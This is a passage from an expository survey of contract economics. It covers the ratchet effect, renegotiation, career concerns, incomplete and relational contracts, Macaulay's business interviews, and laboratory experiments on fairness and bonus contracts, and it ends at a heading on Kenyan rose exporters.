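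The efficient contractor would make 3 by posing as inefficient in both years. The government must therefore pay it at least 5 for reaching 16 in the first year, which is 2 for the burden and 3 for revealing that it is efficient. But at that fee an inefficient contractor would also reach 16, bear a burden of 4.5, keep the profit of 0.5 and turn down the second project. Raising the inefficient contractor's fee does not help, because the efficient one would then need a higher fee as well.

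With only two kinds of contractor, the government can still tell them apart by setting their first-year targets further apart. If it sets the inefficient contractor's target at only 20, a fee difference between 3.5 and 4 ensures that neither contractor gains by posing as the other. To get this information, the government gives up savings in the first year and leaves the efficient contractor a large profit.

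Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved that this escape fails when the contractor's efficiency can take any value in a range. No first-period scheme, however generous, makes every type of contractor reveal its efficiency. Let G be the first-period gain, per unit of cost, from posing as a slightly less efficient contractor. Doing so also brings a second-period profit worth δ per unit today, so the contractor will be honest only if G + δ ≤ 0. Posing as slightly more efficient brings −G now and no loss later, because the contractor can quit, so honesty also requires G ≥ 0. Both conditions cannot hold, because δ is positive.

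Some contractors must therefore behave alike, and when the government is only slightly unsure about efficiency, it does well by setting nearly all of them the same target. Laffont and Tirole conclude that agents in this position can have only weak incentives. If the government could promise to ignore what it learned, it would do best to offer the same one-year scheme twice. But one administration cannot bind the next, and workers similarly doubt that employers would keep such a promise. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished work to avoid looking too productive. This anecdote is weak evidence, but it matches the model's prediction.

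### Removing the risk once the work is done

Even an agent who starts with no hidden information gains some by working, because only the agent knows how hard they worked. The employee in the earlier two-year example, for instance, could earn a guaranteed 100 in an equally demanding job. The best one-year contract pays 104.1 after a success and 85.2 after a failure, or 100.3 on average.

Once the employee has worked, but before anyone knows the result, the risk in their pay no longer serves a purpose. The employer would rather pay a guaranteed 100, and the employee would accept. But an employee who expects this offer has no reason to work, because they will receive 100 whether or not they do.

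Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) showed in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* that when the employer can make such offers, it cannot be certain of high effort. The employee has to shirk some of the time, because an employer that was sure the employee had worked would remove the risk. The contract offers a choice between safe pay, meant for an employee who shirked, and risky pay, meant for one who worked.

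In the example, the safe option is a salary of 94.2, which is what the risky contract is worth to an employee who has shirked. Making the risky option a little safer would save the employer money if the employee had worked. But it would also attract an employee who had shirked, so the employer would have to raise the safe salary too. That extra cost deters the employer from renegotiating only if the chance that the employee worked is at most about 90 percent.

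The result depends on who proposes the new terms. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, Wickelgren (2003) notes that other economists found the original contract could survive if the agent makes the offer. One reason is that an employer may suspect shirking when an employee asks for safe pay.

In a working-paper version of the article, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) see some features of their menu in executive pay. Many executives could exchange an earned bonus for stock options, and some contracts ignored the company's results after an executive retired, even though those results provided information about earlier decisions. Fudenberg and Tirole present this as a casual impression, and tax rules could have produced the same pattern.

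### Working for the next employer

Short contracts can create incentives as well as weaken them, as Holmström showed in a 1982 paper that appeared in a journal only in 1999. Suppose nobody, including the employee, knows the employee's ability, and output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Rival employers see the output and bid for the employee each year, so next year's wage equals the ability they infer from this year's output. The employee therefore works to appear able, even though no contract ties pay to results.

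In a two-year model, employers attribute a share k of any surprise in output to ability, where k is the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and luck. One more unit of effort this year raises next year's wage by k, so the employee works until c′(a) = δk. If ability and luck have equal variance, δ is 0.9 and the cost of effort is a²/2, effort is 0.45, compared with an efficient level of 1. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so their estimates of ability are right on average, but an employee who stopped trying would look less able.

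In the second year there is no later wage to influence, so effort is zero. Over a longer career, effort tends to fall as employers become sure of a person's ability. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected several mathematical errors in Holmström's paper but found that its results stayed qualitatively the same. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that concern for reputation can also lead employees to try to impress the market in ways that harm their current firm.

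Holmström's employee wants to look good because other employers see a good result and compete to hire them. Laffont and Tirole's contractor wants to look bad. It knows its own efficiency, and its outside option stays the same however well it does, so only the government profits from a good result. Annual contracts should therefore encourage effort in occupations with public results and many employers, and discourage it where only one principal sees how productive the agent is.

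### Could a cleverer contract fill the gaps?

Maskin and Tirole (1999) raise the main objection to theories of incomplete contracts in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argue that a contract need not describe the future. A buyer and a supplier may not know which part they will need in two years, but still know that it might be worth 20 and cost 4. They can write the contract in terms of the part's value and cost, and fill in the physical details later.

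The parties must then report the values honestly, although no court can check them. One simple method is to have both report to a third party and pay a fine if their reports differ. A party who expects the other to tell the truth then does best by telling it too. More elaborate procedures can prevent the two from settling on the same lie. Maskin and Tirole proved that, under conditions that most models of incomplete contracts satisfy, parties who can commit not to renegotiate lose nothing by being unable to describe the future. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin stresses that they may still do worse than under a fully detailed contract, for other reasons.

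The objection is strong because its opponents also need to assume that people can forecast their profits. The supplier in the hold-up example must do so to decide whether to train its staff. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes the resulting tension between assuming that people are fully rational and assuming that contracts are costly to write.

Hart and Moore replied in 1999 that such procedures fail if the parties can renegotiate. Fines paid to a third party also invite collusion, since one party could deliberately misreport and share the other's fine with the third party. Maskin and Tirole answer that their result survives renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly averse to risk, and that fully rational parties ought to find some way to commit not to renegotiate. Yet according to a textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku, nobody sees these procedures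 in real economies. Hart later dropped the assumption of full rationality and studied how contracts shape what people feel they deserve.

The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that contracts have gaps simply because the future is hard to describe. It does not apply to the ratchet effect or to Fudenberg and Tirole's result, because in those models a court can verify the relevant outcomes and the problem comes entirely from the parties' inability to commit.

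### Ownership and informal promises

Two firms that deal with each other for years can also rely on unwritten promises, as the relational view holds. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy combined the two explanations in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2001; journal version 2002) by asking how ownership affects the temptation to break a promise.

In their model, a supplier makes a good whose value to the buyer, and to other customers, depends on the supplier's hidden effort and on luck. Both parties see these values, but no court can verify them. The buyer promises a bonus for a high-value good. If the buyer owns the equipment, it also owns the good and can keep it without paying the bonus. If the supplier owns the equipment, a buyer who breaks the promise still has to buy the good at a price halfway between its value to the buyer and its value elsewhere.

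Suppose the good is worth either 30 or 40 to the buyer, who promises to pay 10 more if it is worth 40. The two parties' combined temptations are as follows.

| Value to other customers | Buyer owns the equipment | Supplier owns the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 24 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 or 24 | 10 | 15 |

As in Levin's model, the promise holds only if the present value of the future surplus from the relationship is at least as large as the total temptation. If that value is 8, the parties need separate ownership and a stable market. If it is 12 and the market is volatile, the buyer has to own the equipment. Otherwise, the supplier would be tempted to sell elsewhere when prices were high, and the buyer would be tempted to renegotiate when they were low. This may explain why companies so often say they bought a supplier to secure their supplies, even though a market should be able to provide them.

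A company also cannot bring a supplier in-house and reproduce market incentives by promising the old market price as a bonus. The company would be tempted not to pay, and losing the relationship would not deter it, because the relationship would be worth no more than going back to the market. A mediocre market can likewise prevent a better employment relationship, because the parties lose too little when the relationship ends.

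Baker and colleagues predict that independent contractors will receive larger bonuses than employees in similar circumstances, which researchers could check in payment records. Theories of ownership that leave out repeated dealing are harder to test because they depend on how much each investment would improve a party's bargaining position, which few records show. The model leaves out formal contracts, so the comparison is cleanest for work whose quality no written term covers.

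## Fourth explanation: norms, fairness and the limited use of law

The first three explanations assume that people keep a promise only when it benefits them. Legal scholars and sociologists who study business start instead from people's shared ideas of decent conduct. They argue that these ideas settle much of what the written terms leave out, so firms often do not need detailed contracts. Haggling over every contingency or threatening to sue can also damage a good working relationship.

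### Macaulay's interviews in Wisconsin

Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms for *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery. He wanted to know how far businesses planned for what might go wrong and how far they relied on the law to make each other perform.

Companies planned important deals carefully. When the Empire State Building was sold, more than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract. For routine orders, companies relied on standard terms printed on the back of their forms. Macaulay requested copies of these forms from about 6,000 manufacturers. About 1,200 replied, and 850 of them used standard terms.

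The printed terms often did not amount to an agreement. A buyer would send an order with one set of terms, and the seller would acknowledge it on a form with another. A clerk would check that the goods and the price matched, then file both. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed said the two sets frequently conflicted. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that, depending on the year, 60 to 75 percent had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

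Firms seemed to care least about whether a court would enforce the deal. Seven interviewees said their firms regularly promised to supply whatever quantity a customer turned out to need, an arrangement that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. None of the seven thought this mattered, though three were company lawyers who knew the law.

Firms relied on the law even less once a deal was under way. Legally, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller the lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to be able to cancel if they paid the seller's major expenses, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept such cancellations. When a dispute arose, people usually telephoned each other and worked out a solution, often without mentioning the contract. Only five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute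 where both sides had lawyers, and none had been through a trial.

Macaulay gave several reasons why this worked. Buyers could test most products, which left little room for honest disagreement. Salespeople and purchasing agents had sometimes known each other for decades, and unhappy customers rarely ordered again. Business people also widely accepted that they should honour commitments and stand behind their products. Some thought a detailed contract would do harm, because the other side would then do only what the contract required. Others wanted to keep their own obligations flexible.

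Firms still found contracts useful in some situations. Within a company, the production manager could learn from a written contract what the sales department had promised, and the contract could stop salespeople from making concessions without permission. Three makers of specialized machines took care to reach full agreement with their customers. Two of them had a large part of their capital tied up in each machine, and the third had seen a customer sue a competitor for more than half a million dollars. Firms were also more willing to sue once a relationship was over. Macaulay thought the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was probably one involving a dealer whose franchise the manufacturer had cancelled.

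### Macneil's discrete and relational exchange

The legal scholar Ian Macneil built a general theory of contract on the view that classical contract law did not describe how people do business. Macneil (1979), in *Essays on the Nature of Contract*, places exchanges on a spectrum. At the discrete end, two strangers meet at noon, and one agrees to buy the other's horse for $10 at sundown. They settle everything at once and expect never to meet again. Marriages, law partnerships and employment are at the relational end. People in these relations share benefits and burdens, expect trouble and do not try to settle the whole future in advance. Friendship, reputation and morality are part of the relation. Macneil's idea is broader than the relational contract in Levin's model, where only the value of future dealings holds the parties together.

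Campbell (2004), in *Ian Macneil and the Relational Theory of Contract*, argues that Macneil's main point was that every contract depends on social relations, and that many readers misunderstood the spectrum as describing a special class of relational contracts. Macneil wrote that "contract between totally isolated, utility-maximising individuals is not contract, but war". Even the sale of the horse requires a common language and some assurance that the buyer will not steal it.

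He listed ten norms, or standards of proper conduct, that he found in all contracts:

- role integrity (acting as others expect of a supplier, an employer and so on)
- reciprocity
- carrying out plans
- giving effect to consent
- flexibility
- solidarity (preserving the relations that make exchange possible)
- protecting what people have relied on and been led to expect
- creating and restraining power
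- using proper means
- harmony with the surrounding society

The list describes business life well but is little help in predicting what people will do. A supplier who insists on the agreed delivery date is following the norm of carrying out plans, and one who waives it is following the norm of flexibility. To predict which a supplier will do, one has to know how much weight each norm carries in that trade.

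### Contracts that firms consult but do not enforce

Later studies found more formality than Macaulay did. *Institutionalizing Industry* (1996) repeated his research with 37 manufacturers and found that they had begun to use a new kind of long-term agreement as they moved from mass production to more flexible methods.

Diamond, cotton and grain merchants have largely left the public legal system, but their trade associations settle disputes through private legal systems. In *Private Ordering, Social Capital, and Network Governance in Procurement Contracts*, Bernstein compares these merchants to large industrial buyers, who also design their supply arrangements to limit the role of law. Bernstein (2016), in *Beyond Relational Contracts*, found that the master agreements between Midwestern equipment manufacturers and their suppliers were mostly not meant to create legal obligations. Yet Bernstein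 describes these relationships as long and highly cooperative, with substantial relationship-specific investments. The theory of hold-up suggests that firms would hesitate to make such investments without some protection, so these firms must have found it outside the courts.

For *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic (2016) interviewed 30 businesses in California. Twelve, all small, did not consider themselves innovative and described much the same practices as Macaulay's firms. For example, one clothing manufacturer's order form did not allow customers to cancel, but in practice they could cancel early. If they cancelled later, the manufacturer might ask them to take the half-finished clothes at a discount.

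The other 18 businesses, which had between ten and 75,000 employees, described relationships that were important for innovation. Many spent a lot of time and money on formal contracts, updated them and consulted them when problems arose. But they had almost no intention of suing. They thought courts were too slow and expensive, and damages would not reflect the value of a lost technology. They relied instead on reputation and the threat of ending the relationship. One executive knew that memoranda of understanding were legally worthless but used them because they made clear what the parties had agreed.

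Hadfield and Bozovic suggest that these firms needed contracts because they had no customs to rely on. Everyone in the candy business knows what a bad batch is, but two firms developing a new chip may honestly disagree about whether one of them has let the other down. Threatening to leave after a breach works only if both sides agree on what counts as a breach. A written contract, and lawyers who know how to interpret it, can provide that common standard even if the contract never reaches a court.

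Other research on innovation also finds a mixture of formal and informal methods. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) argue that firms developing products together rely on neither complete specifications nor purely implicit understandings. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* presents evidence that firms in highly innovative markets use more formal contracts as they become better connected, whereas they should use fewer if reputation replaced law. The paper's explanation is that a network that spreads news about who cheats can also spread technical secrets. Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, found that collaboration agreements often send different kinds of dispute to different private and public tribunals, so some firms evidently plan for legal disputes.

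### Contracts and what people feel entitled to

Economists have their own version of the fourth explanation, in which the contract itself shapes what people consider fair. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) assume that people compare what they get with the best outcome the contract allowed. In their example, a court can establish whether a wedding caterer served food, but not whether the cake was good. Doing the job well is no more of a burden for the caterer than doing the minimum, so the caterer does it well unless resentful. Hart and Moore call holding back out of resentment "shading". Customers can also shade, for instance by paying late.

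Suppose the catering is worth 100 to the customer and costs the caterer nothing. They leave the price open until the week of the wedding, when neither can find anyone else. The customer then feels entitled to a price of 0 and the caterer to a price of 100. Suppose also that each shades enough to cost the other 0.2 for every 1 they feel deprived of. If they settle on 50, each costs the other 10, so the joint gain is 80 instead of 100. A price of 70 would please the caterer more and the customer less, but the total loss would still be 20. They could have avoided this loss by fixing a price six months earlier. Competition among caterers would have made that price seem reasonable, and neither side would have felt entitled to a better one.

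But a fixed price has a disadvantage if values and costs can change. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, the parties trade only if both gain at the agreed price. The table shows their joint gain under three contracts, again with shading of 0.2.

| Value to buyer | Cost to seller | Price fixed at 9 | Price fixed at 10 | Price left open between 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
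| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |

The flexible contract allows trade in every case, but in the third the parties quarrel over the difference between 9 and 10. If the three cases are equally likely, the flexible contract is clearly best. If the second case is less than a fiftieth as likely as the third, a fixed price of 9 is better.

The parties should therefore fix the terms on which their interests conflict most, such as price, and leave open the terms on which they conflict less. This resembles an ordinary job, in which the wage is fixed and the employer chooses the tasks. The model explains simple pay and vague duties without assuming hidden effort or repeated dealings.

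Hart and Moore acknowledge that their behavioural assumptions are strong and that no single earlier experiment supported them exactly. Hart, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points: Experimental Evidence*, later found much more shading under flexible contracts than under rigid ones.

Their result seems to contradict what Macaulay heard from business people, who said they welcomed vague obligations. One possible reason is that Macaulay's firms had customs for filling the gaps, which left less room for rival claims. If so, vagueness should cause the most resentment in new industries, where Hadfield and Bozovic found firms writing detailed contracts.

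### Decency or self-interest

Interviews like these can show that a practice exists, how it works and what reasons people give for it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. In a comment published with Macaulay's article, the sociologist William Evan asked how often firms ignored contract law and under what conditions. Macaulay himself warned of sampling bias, since his companies included, for example, no makers of food or textiles. None of his 22 purchasing agents and sales managers had been through a trial, but even if they had been a random sample, one in eight of all such people could still have been through one. In the Californian comparison, the innovative firms were often larger and answered questions about a different kind of relationship, so innovation alone may not explain the contrast between the two groups.

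Court records also leave it unclear how much the law influences contracting parties. Macaulay noted that private contracts accounted for only 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in US federal district courts in the 1961 fiscal year. But people may settle because they know what a court would decide, and he observed that legal rights could influence a negotiation even if nobody mentioned them.

It is also hard to tell whether people behave well because they think they should or because they want more business. One purchasing agent told Macaulay that a person avoids lawyers "if he wants to stay in business because one must behave decently", which gives both reasons. A clothing manufacturer that shares a customer's loss may be acting fairly or investing in the next order. The United Airlines pilots who worked to the letter of their agreement in 2000 may have felt cheated, but they were also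 bargaining for a raise.

The two motives lead to different conduct mainly when there is no future business to protect. The dealers who sued after losing their franchises acted consistently with self-interest, since they no longer had a relationship to lose. But Macaulay thought some executives sued for revenge when the likely costs exceeded the likely gains, which self-interest does not explain.

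Norms can matter even among people who care only about profit, because future business can enforce a promise only if both sides agree on what counts as breaking it. Hadfield and Bozovic learned that a customer who orders the wrong shopping bags has to accept them, while a clothing manufacturer that fails to double-check a customer's mistaken order bears the whole loss. The prospect of future orders can explain why firms follow the rule in their own trade, but not why the rules differ, since repeated dealing could sustain either one.

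## Do people keep promises for future gain or from fairness?

In a laboratory, experimenters can remove the prospect of future business and see whether people still keep their promises. The relational account predicts that they will stop, while the fairness account predicts that at least some will still work hard in return for a generous wage, or pay a promised bonus, even when the other party is a stranger they will never deal with again. The relational account also predicts that selfish people who all know which period is the last will not keep promises even in the first period.

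### Fixed partners and strangers

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested these predictions in an experimental labour market with 238 students in Zurich. Each session had seven firms, ten workers and 15 periods, and everyone knew that the 15th was the last. In each period, a firm could hire one worker. It offered a wage between 1 and 100 and asked for an effort level between 1 and 10, either publicly or privately to a worker of its choice. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10, and higher effort cost the worker more. Workers without a job received 5. The instructions referred to buyers, sellers and quality so that participants' ideas about employment would not influence their choices.

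The experiment had three versions.

| Effort | Identification numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | Fixed | Mostly public offers and one-off trades, with no sharing of gains |
| Unenforceable | Fixed | Mostly private offers, with high effort and equal sharing of gains in lasting pairs |
| Unenforceable | Scrambled every period | No lasting pairs possible, average effort 3.3 |

Firms did not care whom they hired when they could enforce effort, but when they could not, they rehired workers who had performed well and dropped those who had not. Brown and colleagues compare the resulting market to "bilateral trading islands". Successful pairs had generous wages and high effort from the start. Convenience alone does not explain why participants formed lasting pairs, because they could have done so just as easily when effort was enforceable.

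*On Reputation* (Fehr, Brown and Zehnder, 2008) reports an average effort of 3.3 among workers whose identities were scrambled so that they couldn't build reputations. Selfish workers would have made the minimum effort of 1, so some workers repaid a good wage with extra effort even though they had nothing to gain by it. But fairness alone left average effort far below the efficient level of 10.

In a follow-up experiment reported in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008) found that effort fell sharply towards the end when workers had fixed identities, but not when the experimenters scrambled the identities. Many workers had evidently been working to get the next offer.

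### Selfish workers who imitate fair ones

Fairness alone does not explain why effort was higher when partners could meet again, or why it then collapsed. Some people also cooperated when the end was known, which future gain alone does not explain. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, conclude that standard game theory cannot explain the results of such experiments.

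David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proposed a solution in 1982. If people know that some others are fair, selfish people can gain by pretending to be fair. Suppose high effort is worth 70 to a firm and costs the worker 10, while minimal effort is worth 10 and costs nothing. Fair workers respond to a wage of 30 with high effort, even in the last period, while selfish workers do so only if they gain from it. A firm could also hire a worker for 5 and expect minimal effort, for a profit of 5.

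If a share p of workers is fair, a firm that pays a wage of 30 in the last period earns 10 + 60p − 30 on average, which is at least 5 if p is about 42 percent or more. One period earlier, a selfish worker who shirks saves 10 but reveals their type, and then earns 5 instead of 30 in the last period. Everyone therefore works hard until the last period, when the selfish workers stop. With fewer fair workers, the firm would not pay 30 in the last period, but over longer horizons a smaller share can be enough, because selfish workers have more future wages to protect.

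Selfish workers' imitation of fair ones also explains why the prospect of future dealings can have a large effect even when both sides know when the relationship will end. The two motives strengthen each other, because the presence of fair workers makes a reputation for fairness worth having, which leads selfish workers to act as if they were fair.

### Three contracts for people who meet once

In the Zurich market, only the workers could choose whether to perform. In *Fairness and Contract Design*, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) also gave principals a promise they could keep or break. The participants, students in Munich, played for ten periods and never met the same partner twice. Nobody learned what a partner had done before, so nobody could build a good reputation.

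Effort again ranged from 1 to 10 and brought the principal 10 per unit. Level 4 cost the agent 4, level 7 cost 10 and level 10 cost 20. The principal could choose among these contracts:

- **Incentive contract.** The principal paid 10 for a system that detected shirking a third of the time, and could then impose a fine of up to 13. The expected fine of 4.3 was enough to enforce an effort level of 4.
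- **Trust contract.** The principal paid a fixed wage and asked for effort in return.
- **Bonus contract.** The principal paid a wage and announced a bonus, but decided whether to pay it after seeing the agent's effort.

If everyone is selfish, an incentive contract gives the principal a profit of 26, and both of the others are useless.

In sessions without bonus contracts, the incentive contract's share rose from just under half in the first period to over 80 percent in the last three, according to an earlier version of the paper (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2005). But many principals asked for more effort than the fine could enforce. They lost 7.6 on average on those contracts, while principals earned 8.6 on incentive contracts with an enforceable target. With trust contracts, principals lost 2.4. Raising the wage by 10 increased effort by only 0.4, which was worth 4 to the principal.

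Once bonus contracts were available, principals chose them 88 percent of the time and never offered a trust contract. Average effort under bonus contracts was 5.2, compared with 2 to 3 in most periods under incentive contracts. Principals earned an average of 27 from bonus contracts and lost an average of 9 on incentive contracts, partly because few of them bothered to learn how to set an enforceable target.

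Bonuses averaged 10.4 on top of a wage of about 15, rising from zero for the lowest effort to nearly 30 for the highest. Principals varied greatly, however, and paid nothing in 21 percent of the cases where the agent had done more than the minimum. Announcing a bonus that was 10 higher raised the actual payment by only about 1.2, so principals seem to have been rewarding effort more than keeping their word.

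Fehr and colleagues tested whether participants were following habits from real employment, where firms have reputations to protect, by describing the same game as a sale. In real markets, sellers usually have more reputation at stake than buyers, so habit should have led buyers to pay in advance and trust the seller. Instead, buyers chose bonus contracts 85 percent of the time, and those contracts produced twice as much effort as incentive contracts.

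### Why a bonus works better than a generous wage

Both the bonus contract and the trust contract depend on fairness, so fairness alone cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Fehr and Schmidt had published a model of fairness in 1999 that can. A fair person with income x, whose partner has income y, has utility

x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0),

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Giving a partner 1 narrows the gap by 2, so a person who is ahead will share equally if β is above one half. From earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt had estimated that about 40 percent of people would do so.

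Under a trust contract, a fair agent works until both incomes are equal, 10e − w = w − c(e). Raising the wage by 1 opens a gap of 2 between the incomes, and each extra unit of effort closes it by 10 + c′(e). Effort therefore rises by at most 2/11, or about 0.18. Since only 40 percent of agents respond, the principal gets at most about 0.07 more effort on average, worth 0.7, for a wage increase of 1.

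Under a bonus contract, a fair principal pays a bonus that makes the two incomes equal. At a wage of 15 and an effort of 7, that bonus is 25. The agent has a 40 percent chance of meeting a fair principal, so the seventh unit of effort adds 2.4 to the expected bonus and costs the agent 2. The eighth adds 2.6 but costs 3, so selfish agents choose 7. Fair agents choose only 2, because with more effort they might earn less than a principal who pays no bonus. The predicted average effort is 5, close to the 5.2 observed in the experiment.

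In this model, most of the effort under a bonus contract comes from selfish agents hoping to meet a fair principal. An observer who saw only their hard work might mistake it for fairness. The model fits the results impressively well given that its main number came from other experiments, though other theories of fairness might also fit them.

### Changing what the future is worth

In the first Zurich experiment, a dismissed worker might have no job in the next period. In a later version of *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) reversed the numbers, with ten firms and seven workers, so anyone who lost a job could easily find another. On the relational view, this should weaken the threat of dismissal. Lasting pairs became less common, mainly because workers more often turned down a renewal and moved to another firm, but average effort was almost identical. Firms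 competing for workers paid higher wages, and workers outside lasting pairs responded with more effort, so fairness seems to have made up for the weaker threat.

Erkal, Wu and Roe (2021), in *Putting relational contract theory to the test*, varied the discount factor. Participants' actual performance responded to it, as the relational account predicts, but the performance they wrote into their contracts did not. They also often punished a broken promise in ways that reduced the joint surplus. This counts against Levin's strongly optimal agreements, in which the parties punish an offender by shifting the surplus without reducing it. Anger could explain such punishments, but people may also find a simple punishment easier to agree on than a clever one. In related experiments, Wu (2020), in *Determinants of Relational Contract Performance*, found that a history of cooperation could matter at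 least as much as the theory's conditions.

Experimenters can also vary when someone has a reason to keep a promise. Fahn (2020), in *Reciprocity in Dynamic Employment Relationships*, describes an experiment by Boosey and Goerg in which a manager and a worker met for two periods. Workers produced considerably more when the manager could pay a bonus between the periods than when the manager could pay it only at the beginning or the end. A manager who pays between the periods can still benefit from the worker's goodwill in the second. Workers made some effort even without a bonus, which again suggests some concern for fairness.

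In repeated games with no fixed end, future gain seems to be a stronger motive than fairness. Fahn cites two studies of the prisoner's dilemma that found this, one by Reuben and Suetens and one by Dreber and colleagues. A third study, by Cabral and colleagues, used a different game and found that future gain was the main motive but that people also returned kindness for its own sake.

### From bonuses to goodwill over a career

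Fahn's model combines both motives in a job with a known retirement date. The worker responds to a generous fixed wage with extra effort, but only if the firm has kept all its earlier promises. A firm that withholds a bonus loses both the relational contract and the worker's goodwill, so it has something to lose until the worker's final year.

Suppose that in the final year a wage of 10 would lead a worker with goodwill to produce 16, while a worker without goodwill would produce nothing and receive nothing. Goodwill is then worth 6 to the firm. With a discount factor of 0.9, the firm can credibly promise a bonus of up to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 in the second-to-last year. If goodwill and the bonus together are worth 8 in that year, the firm can promise up to 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 6 = 12.1 in the third-to-last year. Effort stays at its highest level as long as the firm can credibly promise a large enough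 bonus to sustain it. The largest credible bonus shrinks as retirement approaches, so the firm eventually relies more on generous fixed wages, and effort falls.

In the model, guaranteeing a salary in advance can also make a discretionary bonus more credible, even though a fixed salary seems to weaken incentives. If a court would enforce the final wage of 10, a firm that withheld the earlier bonus would still owe that wage and would lose the whole 16 that the worker would have produced. The largest credible bonus then rises from 5.4 to 14.4.

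Some evidence supports the prediction about late careers. Fahn, Schade and Schüßler (2017), in *What Drives Reciprocal Behavior?*, used survey data on about 8,000 German employees. Those who described themselves as more inclined to return favours were more likely to work overtime, and this link was much stronger among workers aged 60 and over. The difference between age groups appeared under several age limits and measures of overtime, though its statistical significance varied. Overtime is a crude measure of effort, and people who are still working at 60 may differ from those who have retired.

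The same pattern would appear if selfish workers were imitating fair ones, because they have less reason to do so as retirement approaches. Fahn's model better explains why many relationships in laboratory markets end early. If firms think most workers are fair, they may demand high effort immediately, knowing that selfish workers will refuse and lose their jobs. Selfish workers who were imitating fair ones would comply and stay.

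### What a laboratory market leaves out

Laboratory experiments can identify causes that are usually hard to find in company records. The experimenter knows what effort costs and decides who can meet again. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt matched people at random, so they could see how the same agents behaved under different contracts, whereas in a real firm a bonus scheme might work well because it attracts fair-minded people.

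The same control removes much of what happens in employment. Participants in Zurich earned about 20 dollars an hour for a two-hour session, so nobody's career or home was at stake. Employers and staff normally choose each other. They may also deal with each other for decades, rather than for fifteen periods in one afternoon, and become friends or come to dislike each other. However, Linardi and Camerer (2010), in *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?*, replicated the basic pattern of the Zurich market with two other groups, so it is not limited to the Zurich students.

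Fehr, Brown and Zehnder review field experiments on fairness in which temporary workers entered data, stuffed envelopes or planted trees for a wage that the experimenters varied. A wage below what workers expected reduced output substantially, but an unexpected raise often had little effect. In one study, only workers who had thought their previous wage unfair responded to a raise. In another, a wrapped gift increased effort much more than cash of the same value. A generous wage may therefore motivate people only if they see it as kind, and many employees may regard a good salary as merely what the job is worth.

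A better test would first measure how fair each person is in a single anonymous game, then let them work in a market with a known last period. *Social Preferences and Relational Contracting Performance* reports that such a measurement predicted how participants later behaved in a contracting market. Experimenters could then change what people know about one another.

| Change to the market | Only future gain matters | Only fairness matters | Selfish workers imitate fair ones |
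|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who is fair | Minimum effort throughout | Fair workers return good wages throughout | Selfish workers work hard until near the end |
| Firms learn who is fair | Minimum effort throughout | Fair workers return good wages throughout | Selfish workers stop at once |

The second row would also separate imitation from Fahn's model. If firms know who is fair, nobody can gain by building a reputation for fairness, but a firm can still lose a fair worker's goodwill. Bonuses should therefore continue to motivate fair workers until shortly before the end. An employer of temporary staff could run part of this test with larger stakes by randomly choosing which jobs can be renewed and telling workers before they start.

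## Does future business discipline firms in real markets?

According to the relational account, the dynamic enforcement constraint also applies to firms that trade with each other for years outside the laboratory. They will promise each other no more than their future trade can support, and they will break promises when an unexpected event makes cheating worth more than that trade. If courts or norms mainly enforce the promises, a sudden chance to profit by cheating should matter much less.

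### Measuring the temptation to cheat

Trade records usually show what firms delivered, but not what they had promised. The value of a relationship is even harder to observe, because it depends on how patient the parties are and what each expects the other to do. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, review studies that instead measure how much a firm could gain by cheating. If a firm kept a promise when breaking it would have made 100, keeping the promise must have been worth at least 100 to the firm.

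The method works best when firms can also trade in an open market with known prices. Kenyan rose growers can sell through the Dutch auctions, which inspect the flowers and make sure the buyer pays. They can also ship directly to a foreign wholesaler, who might refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in bad condition, which a court would struggle to verify. Of 74 growers who answered a survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered volumes, quality or delivery dates.

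Suppose a grower has promised a wholesaler 10,000 roses at 12 cents each, but the auction price that week is 20 cents. The wholesaler could save €1,200 by keeping the roses without paying, and the grower could gain €800 by selling them at auction instead. Together these gains equal €2,000, the auction value of the roses. Raising the contract price would reduce the grower's gain from breaking the promise and increase the wholesaler's by the same amount, so the total would not change. Both will keep their promises only if the discounted value of their future trade is at least €2,000. One exporter gave a similar reason for not linking contract prices to the auction, saying that the buyer and grower have to trust each other.

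### What a Valentine's Day order reveals

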